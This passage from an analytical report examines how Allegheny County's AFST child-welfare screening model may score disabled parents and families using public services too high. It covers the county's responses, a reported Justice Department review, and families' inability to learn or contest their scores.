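The argument about removal also applies to disabled parents. Version 1 of the model used records of publicly funded behavioural health care, which generally covers treatment for mental illness and addiction. Families who pay privately for the same treatment have fewer records in county data. One caseworker expected a family on welfare to score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, "because those people go to private therapists".

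Six caseworkers and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they had little. One caseworker was reviewing a report on a family that had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and had several earlier reports. The caseworker predicted a high score, and the tool then returned a 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report anyway, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have served no purpose.

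The county has answered part of this criticism. It states that for 45 percent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits had. It also dropped public assistance from the model in Version 2. This response addresses poverty more than disability, and it does not explain how receiving benefits was related to scores for the other 55 percent.

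The Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported in January 2023 that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division was examining the AFST for possible discrimination against families with disabilities, after people filed complaints the previous autumn. The department does not appear to have announced a finding, a settlement or an end to its review since then.

The county told the Associated Press later that year that the model had used data tied to disabilities because they help to predict removal, and that updates had taken some of them out. Predictive value does not fully justify using such data. If caseworkers are too quick to remove children from parents with a mental illness, a record of treatment will predict removal very well, and using it will send more investigators to those parents.

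In 2015, the Justice Department and the federal health department advised child welfare agencies to assess parents with disabilities individually, not by stereotype. An override lets staff do this before anyone visits the home. For example, a supervisor can see that a mother's depression is being treated and is unrelated to the allegation. The county could argue that the investigation is itself an individual assessment, but the family would still have to go through it.

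No published evaluation of the AFST appears to report flags, overrides or later harm by disability. The county could produce a first estimate by comparing families who have behavioural health records with other families at the same score. If children in the families with records were later treated in hospital for injuries less often, the score would be overstating those families' risk.

### What a family can find out

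Families have little chance of raising these issues themselves. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the county did not let families or their lawyers know their scores. Investigators do not see the scores, so they cannot tell families either. Parents may learn what the caller alleged but not that a screen-in default played any part in the visit.

Families usually cannot help a supervisor decide on an override, because staff make that decision before anyone from the county has spoken to them. The main exception is a field screen. None of the county's published accounts of the override process describes a way for a family to contest a high-risk flag, before or after an investigation.

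Suppose the hungry seven-year-old's score includes a jail stay that belongs to another man with the father's name. The father could quickly clear this up, but he doesn't know the score includes it. The screener may not notice the error, and the supervisor sees the same county records. Unless someone corrects the entry, it will still be there when the next report comes in.
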